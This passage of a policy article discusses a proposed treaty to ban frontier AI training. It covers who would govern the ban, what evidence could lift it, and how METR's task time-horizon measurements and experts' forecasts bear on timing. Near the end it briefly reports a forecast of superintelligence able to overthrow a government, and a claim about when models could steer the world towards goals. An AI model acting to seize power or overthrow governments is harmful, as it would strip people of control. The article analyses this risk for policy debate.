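| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A coalition led by the United States and China | Adequate safeguards, potentially after decades |

The statement does not specify who decides. The draft treaty's council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, looks a lot like the powerful global body that worried Ball. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, though they think the present course creates more.

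To get the ban lifted, the company might present years of safety tests on smaller models. Scientists would then have to agree that the results carry over to a far more capable system, and Irving finds the evidence for that missing. The company would also need strong public buy-in, which the statement gives no way to measure. Voters could withhold their support because they feared for their jobs, even if the system was safe.

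### How soon would a ban matter?

In October 2025, Mowshowitz argued that, on the critics' own timelines, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development for the next few years. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had called the statement a "Stop AI" letter but also said he did not expect even human-level AI any time soon. If he was right about the timing, a narrow ban would have nothing to stop in those years.

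The remark was fair to Krishnan, but whether it holds depends on what counts as "reasonable". The draft treaty would halt most frontier training immediately, no matter when superintelligence is expected to arrive. Ball also expected extremely capable systems by about 2030, and he feared that regulators would mistake them for superintelligence.

A year later, the remark is harder to rely on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length was doubling about every seven months. On 20 November 2026 it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tests. By METR's count, the length was about an hour in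 March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

METR obtained the 27-hour figure on tasks with checkable answers. A model that succeeds half the time on such work may still be poor at persuasion or politics, which Ladish included in his account of superintelligence. It also does not necessarily outperform the best humans at anything. The trend could also slow. The measure is better evidence of how soon AI might speed up AI research, which is mostly done in software, than of when superintelligence will arrive.

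One of Ladish's own reassurances rested on a limit that developers are quickly removing. In May he said that models with a time horizon of 12 or 24 hours could not really steer the world towards a goal, and so were not yet aligned or misaligned in the sense that matters most. By METR's measure, public models had passed 24 hours by November, though nothing special happens at that point.

Forecasts have also shortened. Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz now writes in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers may or may not arrive within a year. The leading companies would still lose nothing from a narrow ban if Newport is right, but it could interrupt their main projects in 2027 if Christiano is right.
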